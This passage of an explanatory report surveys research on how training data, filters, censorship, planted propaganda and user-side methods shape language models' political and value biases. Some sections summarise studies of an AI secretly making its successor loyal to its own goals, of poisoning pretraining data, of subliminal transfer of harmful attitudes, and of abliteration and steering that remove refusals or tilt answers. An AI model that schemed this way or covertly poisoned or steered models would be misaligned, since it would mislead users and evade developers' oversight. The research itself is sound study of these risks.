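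These findings about commercial models are correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including what people dare to write online, and companies may put less effort into post-training in some of their languages. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all the results together. Their argument is stronger for China, where they traced state text into a training collection and showed experimentally that such text can shift a model, than for the other 37 countries, where they did neither. The commercial models in the main tests are also old; the newest is from 2024.

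### Adding text did more than deleting it

The Llama experiment added text to a finished base model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text per model, and changed only what the text said about AI. The web contains many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. The researchers suspected that a model might learn from these how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. The method would work equally well for a political question, though this isn't one.

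The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the goals the developers want or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The second action is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

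| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary text plus unfavourable text about AI | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Ordinary text plus favourable text about AI | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Most text about AI filtered out, favourable text added | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and lowered the misaligned rate on the article questions by about 14 percentage points. The favourable text was only about 1% of the training data but lowered the rate by about 36 points, even with all the original text about AI left in. Tice and colleagues suggest that the favourable text had a larger effect because many of its documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The filtered text rarely describes an AI in such a situation.

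The added text closely resembled the test, so the effect looks larger than a curator could usually expect. Language models wrote about 2,800 favourable documents for each article-based question, showing AIs in similar situations. They wrote none for the textbook questions, but the rate fell just as sharply there, so the trained model had not simply memorised the answers. Using fiction about kind AI companions instead, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, worked much less well.

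The 44.7% rate for ordinary web text is weak evidence of a settled inclination, because a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. Base models' political scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. The researchers could afford only one training run for each version, at about $35,000 per run, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

Deleting or editing text is also limited because curators may not know which documents cause a bias. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct way to test a suspected cause. Researchers take a copy of a model saved partway through pretraining, edit the suspect documents in the next batch of text, and repeat that part of the training. Comparing the retrained model with the original shows what the edit changed.

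Language models are often better at working out whom a pronoun refers to when its gender fits the stereotype for the job. In one case, Nadkarni and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by swapping the gender of pronouns in training documents that mentioned certain professions. They conclude that existing ways of finding the relevant documents do not fully explain models' biases. So a curator who has all the training text may edit the obvious sources of a bias and still leave some of it in place. Outsiders can run this kind of test only if a model's makers publish the training data and saved copies of the model.

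### How much survives later training

People seldom use a base model directly, so it matters whether these effects last through post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, based on the examples used for Olmo 3. They also trained versions on the added text only at the very end of pretraining, in an extra 1 billion tokens, half of which were about AI. These versions were trained on less than a tenth as much of the added text, but it was far more concentrated. The figures below are for the article-based questions, asked without a system prompt.

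| Text about AI added | When added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Favourable | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Favourable | Only at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Unfavourable | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Unfavourable | Only at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, the small amount of data added late had a larger effect than the large amount spread across all of pretraining. This supports the suspicion that some of the effect in the Llama experiment came from the timing and concentration of the data.

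Much of the favourable text's effect remained after post-training. The model that saw this text throughout chose the misaligned action 35.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary model before post-training and 21.7 points less often afterwards. The advantage from filtering shrank proportionally more, from 13.8 points to 4.1.

The model trained on unfavourable text throughout pretraining was slightly worse than the ordinary model before post-training but clearly better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. If so, a finished model won't always have the same bias as its pretraining text. But when the unfavourable text came only at the end, the model remained worse than the ordinary one.

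Their post-training was simpler than what leading companies do, and its safety examples dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, not with an AI deceiving its developers. More extensive or better-targeted post-training might have removed more of the effect.

The effect of training on much less data faded quickly. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make a finished chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, more compassionate towards animals. They trained one copy on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports that presented animal welfare as part of good decision-making, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They tested both with 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management, and used another model to grade the answers.

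| Later training on unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents initially had a large advantage, but after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper's list of contributions describes the effect as surviving later fine-tuning, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

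The comparison also doesn't show that documents teach values better than questions and answers do. The model trained on documents learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The model trained on questions and answers scored 10 points higher on the last test than on the one before, although the examples in between had nothing to do with animals. The test therefore partly measures how well a model answers questions in general.

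Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded faster than Tice and colleagues' because they started with a model that had already been through post-training. Tice and colleagues also trained their main models on about a thousand times as much text promoting the desired behaviour, which may also matter.

### How far the effects spread

A curator who adds text on one subject may also change answers on others. In the Llama experiment, training on Simplified Chinese articles made answers about China more favourable in other languages too. The effect was largest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese, and smaller in Korean and English. Answers about other countries changed much less.

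The spread to Traditional Chinese contrasts with the results for NVIDIA's Bolt, whose answers about Taiwan differed sharply between the two scripts. One possible reason is that Llama 2's earlier training data contained too little Chinese to include a separate body of Traditional text.

Training a model on text about one value can also affect related values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents never mentioned people, but models trained on them also showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density. This difference remained statistically significant after further fine-tuning. But the test had only 15 questions, and the researchers did not correct for the chance that some of their many comparisons would look significant by accident.

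Tice and colleagues found a narrower effect. Their favourable text lowered base models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a personality test, but hardly changed broad traits such as openness and agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the differences in manipulativeness and psychopathy. None of these experiments tested whether text on one domestic political issue, such as gun control, changes a model's answers on another, such as taxation.

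The model that writes the added text can matter as well as the text's subject. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used the same templates to generate documents with three different models. A model trained on documents from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.7% on the animal test, compared with 38.4% for one trained on documents from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for one trained on documents from Grok 4 Fast. They trained only one model on each set, so chance may explain some of the gap. But the results suggest that a curator who has a chatbot write the training text doesn't fully control what a model learns from it.

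### Text that outsiders plant

People who don't build a model can also try to influence it by putting text where web crawlers will collect it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of this text would end up in training data. They simulated adding it to the public discussion areas of web pages, then ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3. Only a small fraction of the added text passed, but the web is so large that a widespread campaign could still affect more training documents than Wikipedia contributes.

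They then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. The base models also favoured that company, and the effect was no smaller in the larger models. But after the models were trained to follow instructions, the larger ones kept only a small part of it. The tests didn't cover political claims, and even the largest model had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than most chat models people run at home.

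Real propaganda has already reached the first stage of this process. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, found material from the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, in Common Crawl. DFRLab thinks the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. But curators discard most of Common Crawl before training.

### Why the last curator has an advantage

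Text planted on the web has to get past the filters, make a difference among everything else in the collection, and have an effect that lasts through post-training. Volunteers who fine-tune a finished model avoid all three problems. Their examples are concentrated and come last, and usually no later training follows to weaken the effect. Those first two conditions produced the largest shifts in Tice and colleagues' base models. A few thousand examples can therefore noticeably change how a model answers on the subject they cover, as the scripted articles and animal documents did. On subjects the new examples don't cover, the model may keep much of what it learned from the data its original curators chose.

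## Who chooses the pretraining text, and what do their choices favour?

Suppose a retired miner in West Virginia writes a blog post against a carbon tax. Ettinger and colleagues describe the steps the post would have to pass to become training text for Olmo 3.

### From the web to the training set

For a post to enter the pretraining text, Common Crawl must have copied it, and it must pass automatic rules on spam, adult sites, length and language. Other rules drop pages with too many symbols or too much repeated text.

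Next the team removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the pages still in the set. It then looked for near-copies, such as the same article under a different site's header, and kept only the most recent version. If 500 websites carried identical copies of the miner's post, the post would count once. This limits the influence of anyone who spreads one text across many sites, but also discards a clue about what people found worth copying.

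The team then ranked pages on the same topic by quality score, dropped the lowest, used others once and repeated the best. In one example, the team drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and uses the top 5% seven times.

The team set each topic's share using the trial models described earlier, and the best mixture changed when they weighted the tests differently. None of those tests measured political balance, so the amount of political writing in Olmo 3 is largely a side effect of how much it improved the test results. The training used 3.15 billion of the 9.67 billion distinct web pages.

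Some curators are stricter. The web text for the previous version, OLMo 2, came from the top 10% of pages by quality score, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Others reuse existing work. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes a small model trained on several public collections, with the original curators' quality filters left in place. One team's idea of a good page can therefore shape other teams' models.

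### How a filter learns what is good

A typical quality filter learns from two sets of text, one that the curators consider good and one made up of ordinary web pages. It learns which words and phrases distinguish the two sets, then estimates how likely a new page is to belong to the good one, without checking whether the page is true or fair.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's good pile consisted of Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, as Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) explain in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* The Olmo 3 team used three collections of chatbot-style conversations, in which OpenAI's models wrote most of the answers, and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. So a filter trained partly on the prose of OpenAI's models ranked the web pages Olmo 3 would learn from. A page that reads like a helpful chatbot's answer probably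 had a better chance than the miner's post.

"Educational" filters depend more directly on a language model. A large model such as Llama 3 70B scores a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller program learns to imitate the scores. To find out what raises a page's score, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had another model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same (*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, 2026). The average score from the widely used FineWeb-Edu filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three filters they tested, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages failed a common cutoff in their original form but passed it after the rewrite.

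The researchers also asked people to score 100 pages using the instructions given to Llama. The human scores were on average 0.77 points lower than Llama's. But the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most when rewritten, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

The scoring model often comes from a different country than the text. Alibaba's Qwen scored Arabic pages for educational value in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), as did a model from the French company Mistral for German pages in *From Data to Device* (2026) and OpenAI's GPT-4o for Portuguese pages in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025). The Portuguese-language project used educational value because it found "text quality" too ambiguous to label consistently.

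Filters can also pick up accidental differences between the good and bad examples. In one test in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the good examples happened to be shorter, so the filter learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. The paper argues that filters improve models mainly by removing bad pages, not by finding pages that resemble the good examples. If so, a lenient filter that removes only obvious junk might provide much of the benefit while excluding fewer unusual writers.

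### Whose writing gets through

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was small, with the average score rising by one percentage point for a doubling of local home values or a 14-point rise in the urban share of the population. The school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained about 14% of the differences in scores between schools.

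An article's subject affected its score much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter also gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, so its measure of quality had little to do with accuracy.

Schools in Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher too, but wealth, education and city life could explain this simple correlation. The filter's examples of good text give some reason to suspect a political effect. In 2016, 43% of Reddit's users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative, and the most common news sites in a public copy of the Reddit-linked pages included the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. But *Reuters* and the *Daily Mail* were also in the top ten, and the study didn't test whether the filter scored a liberal argument above an equally well-written conservative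 one.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers in *AboutMe*. They used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to work out who had made each site, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from the same site. Filters trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites and low scores to home inspectors' sites. The quality filters that used a trained model gave slightly higher scores to pages from people in more prestigious occupations.

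Language detectors also excluded some people who wrote in English. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. It misclassified some of the removed pages because they contained foreign names, while others included text in a second language. For the filters that used a trained model, a page's topic often mattered more than where its author lived.

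Two of the results suggest that filters don't consistently favour the powerful or the secular. Individuals' pages fared better than organisations' pages, which the researchers had not expected. fastText, the type of language detector that the Olmo 3 team used, gave particularly high English scores to pages by people who described themselves as Christians, Catholics or missionaries. If a curator kept only the top 10% of pages by that score, 32% of the pages by self-described Christians would remain. Real curators set far lower cutoffs for language, so the practical effect is probably small.

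Filtering most clearly disadvantages African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove text in this variety than text in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so using Wikipedia as a standard doesn't always make a filter more likely to remove African American Language.

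A plain blocklist of words can also have a large effect. Deas and colleagues counted pages in C4, a public collection made from Common Crawl, with and without its blocklist. The list removed about 8% of all pages, but 37% of those that a program had labelled as African American Language. The exact percentages are uncertain because the program made many mistakes. When native speakers checked a sample of the pages it had labelled, they found features of the language in fewer than half, and many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

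None of these three studies measured political opinions. American conservatives are more common in rural areas and among people without degrees, so a filter that gives those writers lower scores could also reduce the share of conservative arguments. But the effects on school newspapers were small, so that filter alone would probably not produce a strong political lean.

### Text that censors have already cleaned

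Some selection happens before a crawler collects any text. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow China's information controls and found text from 325 of them. Besides the articles that the Chinese government writes or directs, covered in the previous section, they were interested in ordinary text from which writers or censors had already removed the forbidden parts. Every remaining sentence may be accurate, but training on that text does not expose a model to what was removed.

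The researchers asked seven Western models to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects, including censored keywords and imprisoned dissidents, in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese. They made each request ten times and used 491 random nouns as a control. To judge the answers, they trained a program to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia subject to censorship, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. When tested on news stories from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*, the program was right 91% of the time.

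Answers from GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2 resembled censored text significantly more often in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional Chinese. ChatGPT's answer to a Simplified Chinese question about the Uyghurs mentioned "some tense relations" with Han Chinese, while its answer to one in Traditional Chinese described camps, surveillance and genocide.

The control weakens the result for Llama, because Llama's answers about random nouns showed the same kind of difference. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with almost no Simplified Chinese answers classed as censored but many Traditional ones. Ahmed and colleagues still report evidence of censorship bias in all seven models, partly because they counted any significant difference in refusals as evidence. But most of the models refused more often in Traditional Chinese, which is hard to attribute to mainland censorship.

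They acknowledge that they don't know what the commercial models were trained on, and that the two scripts differ in culture and in the amount of text available. Censored training text is still a plausible explanation for the GPT-4o and Gemini results, especially because Waight and colleagues showed that state media can shift a model's answers.

If the explanation is right, OpenAI and Google may have imported some effects of Chinese censorship simply by collecting Chinese web pages. Ahmed and colleagues recommend removing such text, but a curator who blocked every site that obeys the censors would also lose most of what people in mainland China write about cooking, football or medicine.

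### What a model never learned

Curators also remove subjects on purpose. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested how well this works. The group trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to dangerous biology. One filter removed documents containing two or more terms from a list of about 6,000, which cut about 10% of the training text. A more precise version sent the documents it flagged to a second program for review.

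The best filtered models did little better than guessing on a test of about 1,200 questions, although their general knowledge hardly suffered. Fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of papers on the missing subject raised their scores, but not to the level of the ordinary model, which remained noticeably higher. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge. By contrast, a safeguard added after pretraining failed after a small amount of either kind of fine-tuning. The filtered models could still use information in the prompt, and did nearly as well as the ordinary model when it included the relevant abstract.

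This matters for uncensored models because abliteration can stop a model from refusing to discuss a topic but can't supply knowledge it never acquired. Teaching a model missing knowledge also seems harder than changing its stance. The 300 million tokens that failed to close the gap here are about 90 times the amount of state media that shifted Llama's answers about China, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and measures. EleutherAI also notes that filtering seems to work for this kind of knowledge but not for toxic language, so deleting texts that express an opinion may be less effective at removing that opinion.

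### Text that other companies' models wrote

Well before post-training, a curator who trains a model on a chatbot's answers also brings in some of its maker's choices. In the selective stage after Olmo 3's main pretraining, sources labelled synthetic supplied about 58 of the 100 billion tokens. These included reasoning written by Google's Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and NVIDIA's versions of Llama. Most of the synthetic text concerns maths, code and factual questions, so it probably contains few political opinions.

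A model may pass on preferences even in text that never mentions them. Researchers reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They delete any answer that contains anything other than numbers.
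3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

If that happened with political views, a curator could read every example and find nothing wrong. But Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and only with add-ons of certain sizes. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. After training with its default system prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but only 12.9% when tested without one. When both training and testing used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the figure was 97.9%.

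*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because the traces that a preference leaves in unrelated text depend partly on the particular model's internal workings. A hobbyist who uses LoRA to train a Qwen model on another Qwen's answers is therefore more exposed to this effect than a company that trains a new model from scratch.

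The results are less reassuring when the generated text covers many subjects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites recent work in which such text passed preferences between different models. *Imprinting* (2026) describes teacher models that were trained to accept harmful behaviour and passed on that attitude through examples containing no harmful requests or refusals. None of this work tested whether political views transfer in the same way.

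More familiar biases can spread too. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared ordinary chat models with models trained on a reasoning model's answers. On harmless prompts, the rate of stereotyping was 4.91% in the first group and 10.50% in the second, while the rate of toxic answers was 17.72% in the first and 20.28% in the second. The figures don't show whether the second group copied the reasoning model's stereotypes or lost some of its earlier training. Either way, a curator who checked only for toxic answers would have missed most of the change.

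### Legal pressure and disclosure

Governments also influence these choices. China has regulated generative AI services since 2023. Ahmed and colleagues report that companies can't legally offer a language model there until it passes tests of whether it follows "core socialist values" and avoids inciting subversion. A developer can try to meet this requirement by filtering the pretraining text, through post-training or with a filter on its website. The base version of Qwen is nearly neutral, which suggests that Alibaba relied mainly on post-training or a website filter, at least for that model.

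In July 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, but a company that wants to sell the same model to the government and the public may adjust it to meet those standards.

Users usually can't see how developers respond to such pressure. EleutherAI says that some developers, including OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss models, report removing unsafe material from their training data, but that none describes its method or how much it removed. It suggests that companies stay quiet to protect their competitive position and avoid copyright lawsuits.

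The makers of Olmo 3 published both their training text and their quality filter. The miner could download the filter, score his own post with it and search the training text for the post. By contrast, Gururangan and colleagues had to rebuild GPT-3's filter from a description before they could test it.

### The curator or the web?

Both influences are visible for African American Language. RedPajama-v2, which was only lightly filtered, had the largest share of any collection, yet the program labelled just 0.18% of its pages as African American Language. Removing every filter would therefore still leave the share far below the proportion of Americans who speak it. Deas and colleagues found that most filters favoured transcripts of natural conversation over song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. They suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

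Yet a single filter can make a large difference. The share was about 0.03% in FineWeb, a general web collection. In FineWeb-Edu, which contains only the FineWeb pages with high educational scores, it was 0.0009%, or about 97% less.

The relative influence of the web and the curator is harder to judge for politics. Ceron and colleagues found very similar political patterns in four differently curated collections, which suggests that the web has more influence. But curators often start from the same crawl and copy one another's filters, so the similarity could also come from these shared practices.

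Researchers could separate the web's influence from the curators' by labelling the political leaning of the same set of pages before and after each filter. Olmo 3's published filters make this feasible, but none of the studies described here did it. On the present evidence, most of the political pattern probably comes from the web, while curators have more influence over which subjects, styles and dialects appear often in the training text.

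## Can an ordinary user correct the bias?

Someone who runs a model at home can't change which web pages its maker collected, but they can try to correct the resulting bias. To succeed, they have to notice the slant, find a way to change it, check that the change worked, and avoid accidentally adding a new slant. The table below lists the main ways to change a slant, from cheapest to most expensive, assuming the user already has a computer that can run the model.

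| Option | What the user has to do | Extra equipment and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another model | Download it and test it | Disk space |
| Write a system prompt | Explain what the model gets wrong | None |
| Supply documents | Find sources on several sides | None, though long documents need more memory |
| Adjust the model's internal numbers | Write code and design a test | Usually a good graphics card |
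| Fine-tune | Prepare examples and run training software | About an hour on a consumer graphics card for 100 examples and a small model |
| Pretrain a new model | Run a large engineering project | About $35,000 of computing for one small experimental model |

### Noticing the slant

People can often tell when a chatbot has an obvious slant. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants checked facts with bots designed to lean left or right, and most of them identified the lean correctly. When participants could choose a bot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Someone who tries several local models and keeps the one that sounds most sensible may also be choosing the one that matches their politics.

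A slant is harder to notice when it changes to suit the user. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Their answers shifted towards the position the user's wording implied and towards any ideology the user stated. A person who writes "illegal immigrants" may therefore get a different answer from one who writes "undocumented immigrants", and both may think the model is fair.

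Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that a model's political answers can change substantially with the politics the asker claims. They gave six models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. When the asker gave no information about themselves, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. The figure fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

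A model may answer a questionnaire as if a particular kind of person had sent it, which makes home testing harder. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. In 75% of cases, the models also predicted that this person wanted the answer more typical of Democrats. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what causes it, but the shift in the answers is large in all six models. It is therefore worth repeating a test in the words the user normally uses, and again while claiming the opposite politics.

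### Switching to another model

Switching models is easy and can make a large difference. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, the original Bolt's paired score for Taiwan's status was 0.65 higher than the original Qwen's in Traditional Chinese. Abliterating Qwen raised its score by only 0.27. In Simplified Chinese and English, the gap between the original models was also about twice the effect of abliterating Qwen. Someone who disliked Qwen's answers about Taiwan would have done better to download Bolt than an uncensored Qwen.

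However, the new model will have its own leanings. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated 1,600 responses from leading AI models to prompts from Reddit users. Liberals approved of the default responses more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, which leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. A model that corrects a slant on one issue may therefore add one on another.

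Users can check for bias by asking two models with different leanings the same question and looking up any points on which they disagree. Answers that agree may still be biased, because the models may have learned from similar web pages.

### Writing a system prompt

A system prompt is free and can work very well on a narrow subject. In four sentences of Traditional Chinese, Ko told the abliterated Qwen that it was the personal assistant of a user in Taiwan, and that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state that has not been under the People's Republic's jurisdiction since 1949. The same prompt set the language of its answers and allowed it to explain Beijing's claims but not to state them as fact.

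| Abliterated Qwen's paired score | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's status, no system prompt | +0.20 | -0.15 | +0.20 |
| Taiwan's status, with system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |
| 1989, no system prompt | +0.52 | +0.42 | +0.67 |
| 1989, with system prompt | +0.90 | +0.86 | +0.82 |

The prompt reduced the gap between the two Chinese scripts on Taiwan's status from 0.35 to 0.02. The scores for 1989 also rose, although the prompt didn't mention Tiananmen. Perhaps the model treated a user in Taiwan as someone who would expect a different account of Chinese history. Its answers to the control questions about other countries remained accurate.

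Ko cautions that the prompt stated the facts the test asked about, so the result shows how readily the model follows instructions, not what it knows. A prompt that asserted the opposite would presumably work as well, though he didn't try one. He also tested the prompt only on yes-or-no questions, so longer answers might still have contained Beijing's vocabulary.

A user can write a prompt to correct the slant only after noticing it, and only on a subject they already know well. Someone who asks a model about an unfamiliar war can't tell it in advance which claims to treat as facts.

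A general request for balance needs no such knowledge, but it seems to correct less of the bias. Debevc and colleagues told models to answer the Political Compass Test as a centrist. In the largest Gemma, with 27 billion weights, the share of economic answers that were "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" fell from 61% to 21%. The share that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%, while answers unrelated to the questions would point left 50% of the time. The share of social answers that pointed libertarian barely changed. The instruction mostly made the model sound milder, which could make its leanings harder to spot.

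Telling a model to take a particular side worked better, but only in the larger models. When told to answer as a right-wing libertarian, the 27-billion-weight Gemma leaned right in 85% of its economic answers. The 4-billion-weight version did so in 53%, barely better than chance. A user whose computer can run only small models may therefore have less control over the models' political leanings.

Faulborn and colleagues concluded that models trained to follow instructions could not be steered to the other side of the political spectrum, but they tested this only by putting each statement to the models in ten ordinary wordings, such as "Please give your opinion on the provided statement". None of the wordings told the model to take a side or mentioned the user's politics. The study therefore shows that the left-wing lean survives rewording, but doesn't show whether it survives an instruction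 to drop it. Törnberg and Schimmel moved all six of their newer models past the midpoint between the parties by adding one sentence about the person asking.

Some positions are much harder to change by prompting than others. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to direct questions with their answers under four other prompting methods. Mistral changed its stance most often, but no model changed its stance under any method on two issues, the oppression of Palestinians and the blockade of Qatar. A prompt that works on one subject may fail on another, so the user has to check each subject separately.

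Arguing with the model is not a reliable way to correct it either. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models could reverse even a strongly one-sided stance when given arguments against it. A model that changes its answer after an argument may simply be agreeing with the user.

### Supplying documents

A user can also give the model documents and ask it to answer from them. Many programs can search a collection of files and automatically put the relevant passages into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This is probably the best easy remedy for missing information, because a model can use information in the prompt even if its makers removed the subject from its training text. The user can also read the documents, which isn't possible with the training text of most models because it is secret.

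The choice of documents then becomes a source of slant. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that the more faithfully a model follows its documents, the more their stance is likely to carry over into the answer. A model given a folder of articles from one think tank will probably repeat that think tank's view, with citations that make it look well supported.

An obvious precaution is to include documents from several sides. Lai, Zou and colleagues tested this in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), using 1,907 questions about American politics. They matched each question with three news articles, from outlets rated left, centre and right, and looked for facts that only one side reported and that might sway a reader. Such facts can be true. In coverage of a special election in North Carolina, for example, the centre article stressed allegations of illegal ballot harvesting in the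 previous vote, while Fox News quoted Donald Trump's attacks on the Democratic candidate.

Even with all three articles in the prompt, eight open-weight models repeated between 41% and 66% of the slanted facts from each side on a sample of 500 questions. Larger models did no better. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 repeated more slanted facts from every side than the 8-billion-weight version.

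A short instruction to stay neutral lowered the share of slanted facts in Qwen2-7B's answers from 10.0% to 6.7%. But the answers also covered fewer of the neutral facts, down from 54.0% to 42.8%. Lai and colleagues conclude that such methods reduce bias largely by making the model say less.

The paper also reports that models favour slanted facts from some sides over others. This evidence is weaker, because the gap the paper emphasises, between the right and the centre, was small and not statistically significant for any individual model. The study also used a program to identify slanted facts, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers. The results still suggest that a balanced set of articles doesn't guarantee a balanced summary. On a subject that matters, the user should read the articles as well.

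### Adjusting the model's internal numbers

Steering is a technique related to abliteration, but it adds a direction to a model's internal numbers instead of removing one. The user records these numbers for two contrasting sets of prompts, averages each set, and adds the difference between the averages while the model is writing. The weights don't change, so the user can switch the effect off. Ko did this on a single home graphics card, but he needed custom code and a carefully designed test.

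He tried it on the abliterated Bolt, whose answers about Taiwan were much closer to Beijing's position in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional Chinese. First he calculated the difference between the two scripts on Taiwan questions and added it to the model. The Simplified Chinese score moved by at most 0.03, except at a setting strong enough to damage all the answers, including those about other countries.

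Ko then built a direction from the difference between answers that took Taiwan's side and answers that took Beijing's, using 144 pairs of prompts. He chose where and how strongly to add it using a rule he had written in advance. On eight new pairs of statements, adding it raised the paired score by 0.05 in Traditional Chinese, 0.06 in Simplified Chinese and 0.04 in English, though the English result could have been chance. The model still tended to answer "yes" when he asked in Simplified Chinese whether the Republic of China (Taiwan) is part of the People's Republic.

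Reversing the direction had a larger effect, lowering the three scores by 0.07 to 0.11 at the same strength and by about 0.2 at double the strength. This is partly because the scores started between +0.65 and +0.79, so they had more room to fall than to rise. Even so, anyone who distributes a steered model could use the same method to tilt it either way.

These gains are tiny compared with the system prompt's, although Ko tested the two methods on different models. Steering is also easy to misjudge. At six of the eight settings he tried, the model became more willing to say "yes" to Beijing's statements than his rule allowed. A user who tested only Taiwan's side would have missed this. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier research in which a direction that worked on some inputs failed, weakened or reversed on others.

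### Fine-tuning on better examples

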